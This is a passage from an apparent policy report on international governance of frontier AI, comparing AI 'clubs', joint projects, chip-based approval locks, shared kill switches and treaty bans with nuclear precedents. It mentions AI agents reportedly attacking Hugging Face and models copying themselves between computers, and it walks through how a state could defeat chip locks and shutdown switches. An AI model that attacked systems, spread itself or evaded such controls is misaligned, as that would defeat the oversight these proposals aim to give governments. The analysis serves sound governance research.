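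An AI hedger would therefore struggle to make either half of Volpe's bargain believable. If it announced that it was ready to build, outsiders could not easily tell whether its engineers were good enough. If it promised not to build, it could not prove its sincerity by dismantling its data centres, because it would need them for hospitals and businesses. A state that wanted only a better health service might also look like a hedger, and Levite's nuclear cases suggest that analysts would often assume it was one.

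AI latency also loses value quickly, whereas plutonium, unlike nuclear facilities and skills, lasts for decades. If frontier training runs grew 10,000-fold between GPT-4 in 2023 and 2030, as Belfield thinks possible, they would grow about 3.7-fold a year. The 100,000 chips that could match a frontier run in 145 days would need about 540 days to match the frontier run of a year later, and five and a half years to match that of two years later. To match that last run in 145 days, the state would have to own nearly 1.4 million such chips, or fewer, better ones.

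But if the computing power needed to match a given model keeps falling by two thirds each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, and the state learns the improved methods, the same chips could match today's model in 48 days after one year and 16 days after two. An excluded state would find it harder to catch up with the club but easier to build something that was dangerous when the club first restricted it. Hedging would therefore add more to the risk that the club wanted to prevent than to the state's ability to compete.

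### What dependent states did in 2025 and 2026

Many governments started buying chips before the United States showed in June 2026 that it could cut off a model overnight. Britain opened its Isambard-AI supercomputer in July 2025 with more than 5,000 advanced chips. That October, Nvidia announced plans to supply over 260,000 chips to the South Korean government and four of the country's largest companies. The EU planned five gigafactories with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. The bloc had committed more than €20 billion to AI infrastructure, while American companies expected to spend over $300 billion in 2025 alone.

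Few of these governments described their plans as hedging, and most also wanted jobs, research and better public services. Segal notes that middle powers hope for an advantage in one part of the supply chain, such as energy or talent, and expect wide use of AI to matter as much as inventing it. He doubts they can achieve AI sovereignty, especially if models start improving themselves rapidly.

The June cut-off made dependence harder to ignore. Canada's government had only gained access to Mythos earlier that month. *US foreign access ban on Anthropic models* (Rieger, 2026) reports that Canadian commentators saw the shutdown as a reason for middle powers to seek guaranteed access to foreign models. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian AI developer Cohere, called the shutdown a "massive wake-up call". He was probably sincere, but Cohere also stood to gain customers if Canadians distrusted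 American suppliers.

Open-weight models are the cheapest hedge for an excluded state. Abecassis and colleagues accept that these models may be good enough for many commercial uses, but doubt that a country can rely on them. One reason is that some licences restrict use. Meta, for example, bans most military applications of its Llama models. But a government might ignore a licence in an emergency. Their stronger objection is that the leading states may ban further releases, which would leave the old copies further behind the frontier each month.

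### The Oxford blueprint

Abecassis and colleagues propose that "bridge powers", countries with considerable AI talent and resources but too little to reach the frontier alone, build frontier models together. If each country backed its own national champion, they would pay for the same infrastructure several times, whereas training one shared model costs the same however many countries use it. They project that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion, up from $3 billion. These projections extrapolate past growth, and other forecasts they cite are higher, some by a factor of ten or more.

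The partnership would bring researchers together at a few central sites and spread other computing centres among its members. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive licences to use the models. Abecassis and colleagues think that existing and planned computing capacity could probably support a frontier model within a few years, but that keeping up afterwards would require much more investment.

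In October 2025, known clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States contained the equivalent of 79,000 H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. The five gigafactories would add at least 500,000 chips, enough to complete the run in the table in about 29 days if the five sites worked together as efficiently as one. But frontier runs will require more computing power by the time the gigafactories open, and most of the chips would come from American companies. The members could reduce their dependence on those companies only by investing in chip production as well.

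The blueprint's estimate of talent is encouraging but imprecise. Of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers on Google Scholar, 87 either work outside the United States and China or come from another country. This would include someone born in Canada who has spent twenty years at an American company. The figure doesn't measure how many researchers would move to those other countries, and highly cited researchers don't always know how to train a frontier model.

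The blueprint by Abecassis and colleagues goes beyond hedging, since they want to develop frontier AI openly. Even if the project never reached the frontier, its members would have better data centres, more trained staff and useful datasets. In The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal*, Nicolas Miailhe, a co-author of the blueprint, adds that pooling resources would give middle powers leverage and a stronger claim to help verify what the leading developers do.

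### Better terms for outsiders

If excluded states could credibly stop relying on the club's models, the club would have a reason to treat them well. Suppose, using invented numbers, that losing access costs a country $2 billion a month until it has its own model, and that building one costs $10 billion. Leaving would cost $20 billion for a country that needs five months to build a model, and $58 billion for one that needs two years. If its own model would serve it equally well, the first country should refuse any terms that cost more than $20 billion, while the second should accept almost any that cost less than $58 billion. Latency could therefore protect a country that never used it. It would also make the country less dominated in Pettit's sense.

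Nuclear history gives some support to this argument beyond the case of Japan. Italy gained a part in NATO's nuclear arrangements after exploring a joint European bomb, and in 2003 Libya gave up its enrichment equipment in return for sanctions relief. Other attempts brought pressure instead. In the 1970s the United States threatened to stop protecting South Korea if it continued its weapons programme. Most of these states wanted protection or goods that Washington could give without sharing nuclear weapons, but a state hedging in AI might want access to the models that the club was trying to restrict.

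### Renewed spread and preventive attack

Critics can reply that if many states kept the option to build, the danger that the club was meant to remove would return. If ten states each had an independent 5% chance of deciding to build in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 40%. The first state to build might also lead others to follow, as Saudi leaders have said they would if Iran built a bomb.

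So far, nuclear latency has led to much less spread than many people feared in the 1960s. Levite's *Never Say Never Again* attributes this mainly to the United States, which created a political climate that encouraged states to stop. American promises to protect allies were an important part of that, and interest in nuclear options has grown as allies have come to doubt those promises. Politicians in Poland and South Korea have called for some form of nuclear capability, and in June 2026 Finland's parliament removed a complete ban on nuclear weapons from its nuclear energy law. An AI club would similarly need to give outsiders reliable access to AI if it wanted them to keep hedging rather than build their own, and the June cut-off gave them reason to doubt they would get it.

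Hedging could also provoke an attack, as it did in Iran. Levite and Dalton find, though, that governments usually put off using force against a state near the nuclear threshold, because an attack may only delay the programme and convince the state's leaders that they need the weapon. An attack on an ordinary data centre would also harm the hospitals and businesses that used it. But a rival that could not tell what the chips were doing might attack out of fear, especially if it thought it had only 145 days to decide.

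Against a friendly state, the club would probably use its control over supplies instead. Nuclear hedgers could learn to make their own fissile material, but nearly all AI hedgers depend on imported chips. If the United States suspected that a country was preparing to train a frontier model, it could refuse to sell it more chips. The country could still use the chips it had, unless they came with the expiring permissions proposed by Belfield and by Hendrycks and colleagues. The club could then disable chips the country had already bought, so a country that wanted to keep the option to build would have good reason to reject this arrangement, or to ask for a say in who could withhold the permissions.

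## Institutions that could constrain the club

Excluded states would have less reason to hedge if institutions gave them some control over the club. Four questions help to compare the designs that people have proposed:

1. Can outsiders see what the members do?
2. Can outsiders block it?
3. Can the members remove the constraint?
4. Does the constraint still bind once one member is far ahead?

Some designs let members block one another but give outsiders no say. A British veto over American training runs, for instance, would help Brazil only when Britain shared its concerns.

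### Promises and vetoes

Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) commits states to negotiate towards disarmament, but sets no deadline and no penalty. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must both hold and conclude such negotiations. The Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, took Britain to the court in 2014, accusing it of failing to do so. Two years later the judges split eight to eight, and the court's president used his casting vote to end the case without a ruling on whether Britain had met its commitment.

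The world's nuclear arsenals shrank from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000. But Washington and Moscow made most of the cuts, and other states could not compel them to do so. New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

Binding rules achieve little more than voluntary ones if the states they are meant to restrain can block them. Any of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution about its own conduct. In February 2022, 11 of the 15 members voted for a resolution telling Russia to withdraw from Ukraine, and Russia vetoed it. In 1986 the United States vetoed a resolution, also backed by 11 members, calling on it to obey a court judgment Nicaragua had won against it. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when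 it orders enforcement. A club could avoid this flaw by suspending a member's vote whenever the others review that member's project.

### Joint international projects

Under the Baruch Plan of 1946, a UN authority would have owned or managed uranium mines, enrichment plants and every other nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb. No state could have vetoed the punishment of a violator. But the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working, while other countries opened their mines and laboratories to inspectors.

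The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to destroy their bombs first and refused to give up its veto. That December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan went no further, since the Soviet Union could still block it in the Security Council. A joint AI project would raise the same question of who gives up its advantage first.

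Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began under a temporary agreement that favoured its strongest member, the United States. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States had 60.1% of the votes in 1964 and was guaranteed at least 50.5%. Fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5% from other members, so the Americans had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it permanently.

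In return for these favourable terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement took effect in 1973 and capped the American share at 40%. By 1979, Intelsat had taken over management from COMSAT, a US company. Intelsat became a private company in 2001, after the Cold War had ended and competition had increased.

Intelsat is good evidence that a state far ahead in a technology may accept limits and even give up its majority. But the United States needed other countries to build ground stations or let Americans build them, and it wanted to win developing countries away from the Soviet Union. Armed forces also set up their own satellite systems, so Intelsat did not control the most sensitive uses. A joint AI project that excluded military AI would leave out much of what other countries fear.

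The uranium enrichment company Urenco divides control more evenly. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany agreed to set it up in the 1970 Treaty of Almelo. The British and Dutch governments each own a third, and two German energy companies own the rest. Each of the three governments can veto the transfer of the technology to anyone else. Plants in France and the United States use its centrifuges as "black boxes", which the operators may run but not open. The arrangement has lasted more than half a century, but it did not prevent theft. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, who worked for a Dutch subcontractor, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan, which used them in its weapons programme.

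Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts Intelsat's rules to AI. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training runs outside the project and hire one or more companies to carry out the project's own runs. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other founders would hold 15% between them. Countries that agreed not to train frontier models would receive another 10%, half of it divided equally and half by population. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%.

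A simple majority would settle most questions, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as whether to release a model's weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The second condition matters because the United States could meet the first alone. Only countries could vote, so if companies bought the whole 23% and votes followed shares, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting shares, or 67.5%. Any four other founders could still block a major decision by withholding consent, but countries outside the founding group could not.

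The plan includes physical safeguards against an American takeover. Half of the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches. If the technology allowed it, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Splitting the weights this way would protect a stored model better than one in use, because a data centre has to decrypt the weights, at least inside its chips, to run the model.

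Forethought presents the plan as unfinished and admits that having so few founders would be unjust to most of the world's population. It tentatively prefers such a project to the alternatives, but worries that it would be bureaucratic and would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would. No government has adopted the plan. Belfield suggests building his own version gradually. The United States and its allies would start with a pilot, expand it if it worked, absorb the remaining projects and finally seek agreements with adversaries.

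### Chips that need several approvals

States could also build a constraint into the chips. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors everything entering and leaving the chip. This "guarantee processor" could confirm, for example, that a developer had trained a model with less than an agreed amount of compute, without revealing the model or the exact amount. It could also block a large training run until several states had approved it with digital signatures. If someone tried to open the case, the device would erase its secret keys and could permanently disable the chip.

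Requiring more than one state's approval has a nuclear precedent. Between 1959 and 1963, British crews operated American Thor missiles in England, and a launch required a British officer and an American officer to each turn a key.

Governments would need a way to change the rules on the chips as AI developed. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest that every state in a small group of "approvers" should sign each new set of rules. Each set would expire after perhaps three months, and chips without an update would then stop working. To prevent one approver from gaining leverage over the others by refusing to sign, a majority could extend the existing rules.

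Unanimity protects each approver from the others, but it lets the approver least worried about a danger block any new safety rule. States could use majority votes instead. If a new rule needed seven votes out of ten, a state would need four votes to block it alone, so major powers would probably each demand at least four. Smaller states could share one place as a collective approver, giving countries such as Brazil and Indonesia a joint veto.

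Outsiders could check the chips' reports if members published them, and a collective approver could block a run. No member could simply rewrite the rules on chips it already had. A state that made its own chips could go back to producing ordinary ones, but the switch would take time and alert the other members.

The main uncertainty is whether the locks would work. Spy agencies would have years to attack the chips in their own laboratories. Rival blocs would also suspect each other of hiding a back door in the design. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each chip could have two guarantee processors, one made by each bloc, and work only when both gave the same output. They think this might double the extra cost of the security hardware, from perhaps 5% to 10%. Other countries could trust such a chip as long as the two blocs did not collude.

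The complete system is still a proposal. Existing confidential computing chips, which encrypt data to protect it from others with access to the machine, provide part of the technology. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the rest might take "several years".

### Shared facilities and collective off-switches

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy tries to combine a joint project with the threat of sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues describe. A new international organisation would gather most of the chips used for frontier AI at a few guarded sites, develop AI there, and monitor everything its systems exchanged with the outside world. Members could use the models for approved purposes and would share the resulting technology. As conditions became safer, members would get back more of the computing power, under quotas that took account of population and need.

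The organisation would punish minor violations by restricting access to its best models, more serious ones by withdrawing all advanced models, and the worst by cutting off computing power. About 30% of the members could vote to switch off dangerous computing anywhere in the system, even if the organisation objected. As a last resort, a state could attack a data centre with missiles, so the sites would be far from cities.

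The low voting threshold is meant to stop powerful members from protecting a friend. As an invented example, suppose there are 20 members, and each of the 19 not under suspicion independently has a 50% chance of voting for a justified shutdown and a 10% chance of voting for an unjustified one.

| Votes needed out of 20 | Chance of a justified shutdown | Chance of an unjustified shutdown |
|---|---|---|
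| 2 | Almost 100% | 58.0% |
| 6 (30%) | 96.8% | 0.9% |
| 11 (a majority) | 32.4% | Below 0.01% |
| 14 (two thirds) | 3.2% | Below 0.01% |

On these assumptions, 30% is sensible. But governments often vote with their allies, and a bloc of six could use the switch as a weapon in an unrelated dispute. If 15 members belonged to a great power's bloc, the other five could not stop it.

The European Coal and Steel Community (ECSC), which began work in 1952, is the model for the organisation's early structure. Its executive, the High Authority, could give binding orders to coal and steel companies, but it needed the member governments' consent for some major measures. In 1959 the governments refused its proposal for emergency limits on coal production. This precedent is reassuring if the main danger is an overpowerful executive, but less so if the main danger is the power of the largest members.

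The strategy is only a proposal, and governments would have to give up an extraordinary amount of control to carry it out. Under it, European states could press reluctant powers to join by announcing in advance what AI development would lead them to intervene. A great power might instead treat such an announcement as a threat and prepare for war.

### One forbidden training run

Suppose the strongest of 20 members wants to train a model the others have forbidden. It has 100,000 chips, enough to finish in about 145 days.

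If a member's chips need approval from several states, an open attempt fails on the first day because at least one state refuses to sign. The member could secretly build a data centre with older chips that have no guarantee processor, but it would need a great many of them. It could also tamper with new chips at the factory. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors examine one in every thousand finished chips. Inspectors would then have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 altered chips, and would almost certainly catch at least one of 100,000. But stealing a finished model might take only one altered chip, which they would have a 0.1% chance of catching.

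A better plan for the member would be to find a flaw that every chip shares and use it to unlock its own chips after delivery. On day 1 it starts the run and makes the guarantee processors report ordinary work. On day 60 a foreign intelligence service becomes suspicious, and the other states draft a stricter rule. The member refuses to sign it, and the rule would have no effect on its unlocked chips anyway. On day 90 the existing rules expire. Unless the other states have the power to extend them, their chips stop working while the member's continue. Even with an extension, their chips remain bound by the limits the member has escaped. On day 145 the member has the only unrestricted model.

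The constraint now gives an advantage to the state that broke it. Aarne and Petrie think this danger could make such an agreement unacceptable to major states. The other members could keep an emergency power to lift the limits on their own chips, but they could also use that power to abandon the agreement.

Under the Multi-Sovereign strategy, the chips are in a shared facility on the member's territory. Monitors notice the training run almost immediately, and the organisation withdraws its best models, but this matters little because the member is training a better one. Six other members then vote to switch off the site. The member expected this, and its soldiers have already removed the inspectors and cut the site's outside connections. If the chips are designed to run until they receive an order to stop, they keep running because the order can't reach them. If they need regular new permission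 to run, cutting the connections stops them, unless the member's engineers have also broken the locks.

The remaining members must then decide whether to bomb the site, and they may well decide against it if the offender has nuclear weapons. The system detects the violation much sooner than the approval chips would, but it fails because one state physically controls the site. Putting half of the chips in other countries, as Forethought proposes for its joint project, would reduce this weakness. The offender could then seize only 50,000 chips, and the run would take 290 days.

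A member might still decide that cheating was not worth it. Aarne and Petrie model an agreement between two rival powers in which staying is worth 1 to each side. Winning the race that would follow a breakdown is worth W, and losing it is worth nothing. Let c be the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both, and w the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins if no catastrophe happens. A power has no reason to break the agreement as long as:

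W × (1 − c) × w < 1

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, the agreement holds while w, the chance of winning, is below about 74%. Two equal powers that can detect cheating quickly might well meet that condition. But if one power is far enough ahead to have a 95% chance of winning, breaking the agreement is worth about 1.28 to it, and it would keep the agreement only if the chance of catastrophe were above roughly 30%. This model suggests that agreements should begin while the powers are still closely matched.

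Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one that relied on locked chips for automatic enforcement. If one side cheats on a verification agreement, the other can detect it quickly and respond in kind immediately, so the cheater gains less of a lead.

### How a leading state could show restraint

A leading state could also try to reassure others by limiting itself, as Ikenberry thinks some hegemons do. Patell and Guest consider how the United States might show that it would not use AI to threaten other countries' survival. A promise alone would prove little, since a later government could break it.

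Spending heavily in advance would not help much either. A peaceful government might spend billions of dollars to reassure its rivals, but an aggressive one would gladly spend as much to delay an attack until it was strong enough to win. A penalty that applies only if a state breaks its promise works better.

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control. It could use them over the internet, but the host could seize or destroy them if the United States attacked anyone. If the chips were worth $500 billion, the threat of losing them might deter an attack that would gain the United States $300 billion, but not one that would gain it $5 trillion. A powerful enough United States might also attack the host at the same time.

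Other measures would require no new technology:

- AI developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that describe how their models should behave.
- The president could appoint military and political leaders with a record of restraint.
- Congress could ban "waived" status for secret AI weapons programmes, under which only a few senior legislators and staff learn of them.
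- Congress could require the president to consult it before a first strike, including a covert one.

The wording of such laws would matter, because an attack by AI systems might involve no soldiers and end within hours. An earlier bill on war powers covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week.

Foreign governments could read these laws and published specifications but could not use them to stop an attack. Congress could repeal the laws, and developers could retrain the models. Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, though several together might reassure a rival already unsure whether the United States could or would dominate it.

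Patell and Guest also discuss weapons that can fire only in response to an attack, and systems that would automatically destroy or lock important American assets after an American first strike. Both could bind a leader more firmly than a promise. But a false alarm could trigger those systems, and nobody yet knows how to make a weapon reliably distinguish defence from aggression. The United States has not adopted this strategy as a whole, and Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that it would now accept the more extreme measures.

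### Evaluators, access, admission and expiry

Some lighter measures are closer to adoption. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Two days later, the Atlantic Council published experts' assessments of these and other companies' commitments in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026).

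An evaluator embedded in a company could notice a secret model or a dangerous test much earlier than an outsider who sees only finished products. Foreign governments would benefit if the evaluator could report to them, or at least publish its findings without the company's permission. METR's public account of how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face suggests that an outside body can report embarrassing facts about a developer. But an evaluator who can see a training run does not thereby have the power to stop it, and a company can withdraw a voluntary invitation. A law could give evaluators that power and guarantee their access. The White House Accord also provides for outside checks, but it is voluntary.

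Guaranteed access to AI would address the fear that the club might cut outsiders off. Under Forethought's plan, countries that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but restricted access over the internet, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. A member that controlled the servers could still end that access.

The chips that Petrie and colleagues propose could provide a stronger constraint. A developer could send an encrypted model to chips in Brazil. Brazilians could use it privately but could not copy it or remove its safeguards, and the developer could not take it back. For this to work, the chips would need permanent authorization to run that model, because otherwise the approvers could disable them by withholding the next update. Brazil would also fall behind unless it received newer models.

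Published admission criteria would make it harder for members to exclude a state for political reasons. The NPT's criterion, a nuclear test before 1967, is clear, but no new state can meet it. States could still meet Belfield's condition for importing chips, which is that they regulate their own AI developers. Those regulations might have to require developers to assess risks before a large training run, protect model weights, report how they use large data centres and pass independent tests before releasing a model.

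Even with clear entry criteria, existing members can keep out a qualified applicant if they hold a veto. The European Union published its entry conditions in 1993, but any member can veto an applicant. North Macedonia became a candidate in 2005 and changed its name to end a dispute with Greece, but Bulgaria blocked the start of its entry talks in 2020. An AI club could let an independent panel decide whether a state meets the criteria, and automatically admit any state that does.

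Expiry dates can give outsiders leverage. The NPT originally ran for 25 years from 1970, after which its parties had to decide whether to extend it. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. The nuclear powers offered new promises, including a treaty to ban nuclear tests, which has still not entered into force. The other states gave up the chance to demand more at a later renewal.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* recommends a temporary arrangement because the first project to develop AGI might turn into a world government. Forethought's draft treaty requires permanent arrangements by 2045 or within five years of AGI, whichever comes first. Five years after AGI may be too late. When Intelsat's members renegotiated, the United States still needed their cooperation, but a state with a long lead in AGI might not need anyone's. Renegotiating earlier, perhaps every three years from the start,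 would be safer.

The treaty would also have to specify what happens if the talks fail. If the old rules continued, the leader could keep its majority by letting the talks fail. It would have a reason to offer better terms if its extra votes lapsed unless the other members and a majority of excluded states agreed to renew them.

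## Ways to reduce proliferation risk without a club

Governments have options besides letting frontier AI spread freely or reserving it for a few states. They could ban everyone, including themselves, from developing more dangerous systems. They could let capabilities spread but prepare defences beforehand. Or they could control only the skills and materials needed for a mass attack. Each of these policies needs an enforcer, and an enforcer strong enough to succeed might gain much the same power as a club.

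### A ban that includes the leading states

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early draft of a worldwide ban, based partly on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a much more detailed draft. It would stop the most advanced AI development until researchers know how to do it safely, which Scher and colleagues think could take decades.

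The proposed treaty would ban training a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations, about a twentieth of what GPT-4 took. Below that limit, developers would need approval for any training that used more than 10<sup>22</sup> operations. People could keep using existing models, but developers could train them further only to a limited extent. Within 120 days, states would have to move every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025, into registered sites that inspectors could monitor.

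A hidden group of 16 H100s, running at 40% of full speed, would need about five years to reach the treaty's training limit. But if better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given model by two thirds each year, then five years from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in about a week. The treaty would therefore also ban research that made general AI more capable or cheaper to train. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and station auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to follow. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to make the ban last.

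Unlike a club, a ban on building superintelligence would require the leading states to stop too. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country racing to build it could be overtaken by a rival, start a war or lose control of its own AI. A ban that held would reduce all three dangers, which would remain if only countries such as Brazil and Indonesia were kept out of the race.

In June 2026 Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the online magazine Persuasion for a ban on superintelligence. He wants the United States to prohibit it at home and work with other countries on an agreement whose members verify one another's compliance. If an outsider tried to build it, members could respond with export controls, sanctions or intelligence sharing. Miotti thinks governments could monitor compliance because a few companies control the chip supply and large data centres are visible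 in satellite images.

Miotti points out that nuclear non-proliferation also once looked politically impossible, and that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. But the nuclear treaty let five states keep their bombs, so it is a better precedent for a club than for a universal ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for a universal ban because it binds all its members equally. Its members have declared 97 production facilities and verifiably destroyed most of them. However, like the Biological Weapons Convention, it banned weapons that the great powers could replace with nuclear ones.

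### Who would inspect and punish

The ban would apply to everyone, but the United States and China would run it. They would be the first members of an Executive Council that could act only unanimously. A Brazilian laboratory that wanted to train a medium-sized model would need written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site. An American laboratory would need the same two approvals, but not Brazil's. Taiwan, which makes most of the chips, would accept inspections without being a party to the treaty. States that refused to join would lose the right to own large groups of AI chips.

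Scher and colleagues based their surprise inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which go ahead unless three quarters of a 41-member council vote against them. Their draft instead requires the whole council to agree, so either superpower could block an inspection of its own sites. The convention's rule is fairer, though no state requested a surprise inspection under it in the convention's first 25 years.

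Punishments could include sanctions, the loss of chips and, as a last resort, sabotage or military attack. Any party with credible evidence that a state was trying to build superintelligence could attack that state, and the other parties would agree not to retaliate. The council would review the attack afterwards. In practice, only militarily strong states could use this right.

The two superpowers could also amend the treaty without anyone else's consent. If they agreed to raise the training limit only for their own laboratories, the universal ban would become a club of two. Scher and colleagues defend the small council because no ban could work without these two countries and a larger council would react more slowly. They expect other powerful states to join the council. A better rule might let the council tighten limits quickly but require most other parties to approve any loosening.

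The ban could also preserve an existing lead, although Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks. American companies could keep using models they had trained before the ban began, and newcomers could not legally train anything as large. Newcomers could still download open-weight models, so their disadvantage would depend on how far those models trailed the best closed ones.

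Scher and colleagues accept that tracking chips and researchers could help an authoritarian government, but reply that without a ban, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. This is a strong reply if superintelligence is likely to arrive soon, but otherwise people would live under decades of extra surveillance for much less benefit. Scher and colleagues also acknowledge that no government yet has the political will for their treaty.

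### Keeping a ban possible

A government that does not want a ban today may want to keep the ability to impose one later, which Barnett and Scher call an "Off Switch". In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes fifteen developments that could remove this ability. He considers four reversible, six difficult to reverse and five almost impossible to reverse. Those five are better algorithms, new methods that need much less training, and three events: somebody creates a dangerous model, somebody releases one, or one starts to copy itself from computer to computer.

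Stopping a developer from training a model is much easier than controlling the model afterwards. A developer may need 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run a copy. The largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, so a developer could not prove to a rival government that it had deleted every copy.

Better algorithms would gradually weaken any limit on training. Estimates of how much they reduce the computing power needed for a given capability range from threefold to sixtyfold a year. The draft treaty would allow training runs of at most 10<sup>24</sup> operations and would require no approval for a run of 10<sup>22</sup>. At the slower rate, a model that needs 10<sup>24</sup> operations today would need 10<sup>22</sup> in a little over four years. At the faster rate, this would take just over one year.

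Barnett wants governments to start tracking chips, keep the supply chain concentrated and encourage small buyers to rent computing power from large data centres. He thinks these steps would be fairly cheap, but they would burden Brazil more than the United States. They would make hedging harder for excluded states and send more customers to the companies that already dominate cloud computing. A club would need many of the same controls, so governments could build them for a universal ban and then use them for a club. Excluded states would therefore have good reason to ask, before the tracking system was finished, for a share in running it.

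Barnett recommends acting early because nobody knows when a ban would become impossible. This is reasonable for steps that governments can easily undo, such as sharing information about data centres. But the same uncertainty could justify ever tighter controls, so it cannot by itself show how far governments should go.

### Preparing defences while capabilities spread

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that AI could soon help terrorists attack power grids or make biological weapons. But she thinks trying to keep such AI from them indefinitely would fail and threaten people's freedom. Governments might be able to restrict the most advanced AI, but a fixed capability, such as helping a novice make smallpox, keeps getting cheaper to reproduce. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year.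 Ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so inspectors would eventually have to watch everyone who owned a large enough plot.

She wants governments to use what she calls the "adaptation buffer", the delay between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone else. In that time, utilities could improve their security and health services could stockpile protective equipment. Governments could also pay for vaccines and drugs that work against many viruses, and prepare to recover from attacks that succeed.

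Suppose power companies need a year to replace vulnerable software. If open-weight models trail the leading ones by four months, as Epoch AI estimates, the companies would finish eight months too late. But if tests provided three months' warning and developers delayed the release of open versions by another six months, the companies would finish with a month to spare. Toner supports both forecasting and limited delays of this kind.

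The time available to prepare also depends on when developers tell governments what their models can do, as *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out. If a company secretly used a dangerous model for three months before reporting it, everyone else could have three months less to prepare.

Societies can also prepare for attacks they cannot prevent. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) distinguishes between discouraging dangerous uses of AI, blocking the initial harm and limiting the damage that follows. To prepare for attacks on a power grid, for example, a government could punish hackers, disconnect critical controls from the internet and give hospitals backup generators, which would also help after a storm. None of these measures requires anyone to decide who may own a frontier model.

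### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also prefer resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm, to restrictions on who may have AI. In their essay "AI as Normal Technology" (2025), they argue that restrictions would make more products depend on the same few models, so one flaw could expose all of them. They develop the argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. If a country relies mainly on restriction, a single discovery that makes training cheaper could leave it undefended. To keep the restriction effective, governments might also have to ban open-weight models, license every release and eventually limit where researchers may travel.

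Their main evidence comes from computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download programs that search software for flaws at a scale no human could match. These programs helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders had better access to their own systems. But most of them only find flaws, which a skilled person must then turn into an attack. Anthropic says its Mythos 5 model can do both, which makes this history less reassuring.

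Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect an easy transition. Schools, hospitals and small government agencies are poorly defended, and helping them requires new laws, money and cooperation among many public bodies. They think governments neglect this work because it is much quicker for a president to restrict a few companies.

Resilience still requires enforcement, but it spreads the work across many institutions. For instance, regulators would have to check that hospitals installed security updates, and legislators would have to fund the updates. This concentrates much less power than a club does, but rich countries could protect themselves better than poor ones. Unless richer states helped pay for protection abroad, dangerous models might spread to countries without good defences.

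### Attacks that may outrun any defence

Critics reply that some attacks may be too fast or too destructive for this approach. Scher and colleagues give biological weapons as a possible example.

The COVID-19 pandemic shows how long it can take to develop a defence against a particular virus. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Britain approved the first fully tested vaccine about eleven months later. Most of the world waited longer. A four-month adaptation buffer would be far too short to develop such a vaccine, and defenders could not infer from a model's general skill in virology which virus to expect. Masks, clean indoor air and early detection are more promising because they work against many viruses, but they might not stop a pathogen designed to evade them.

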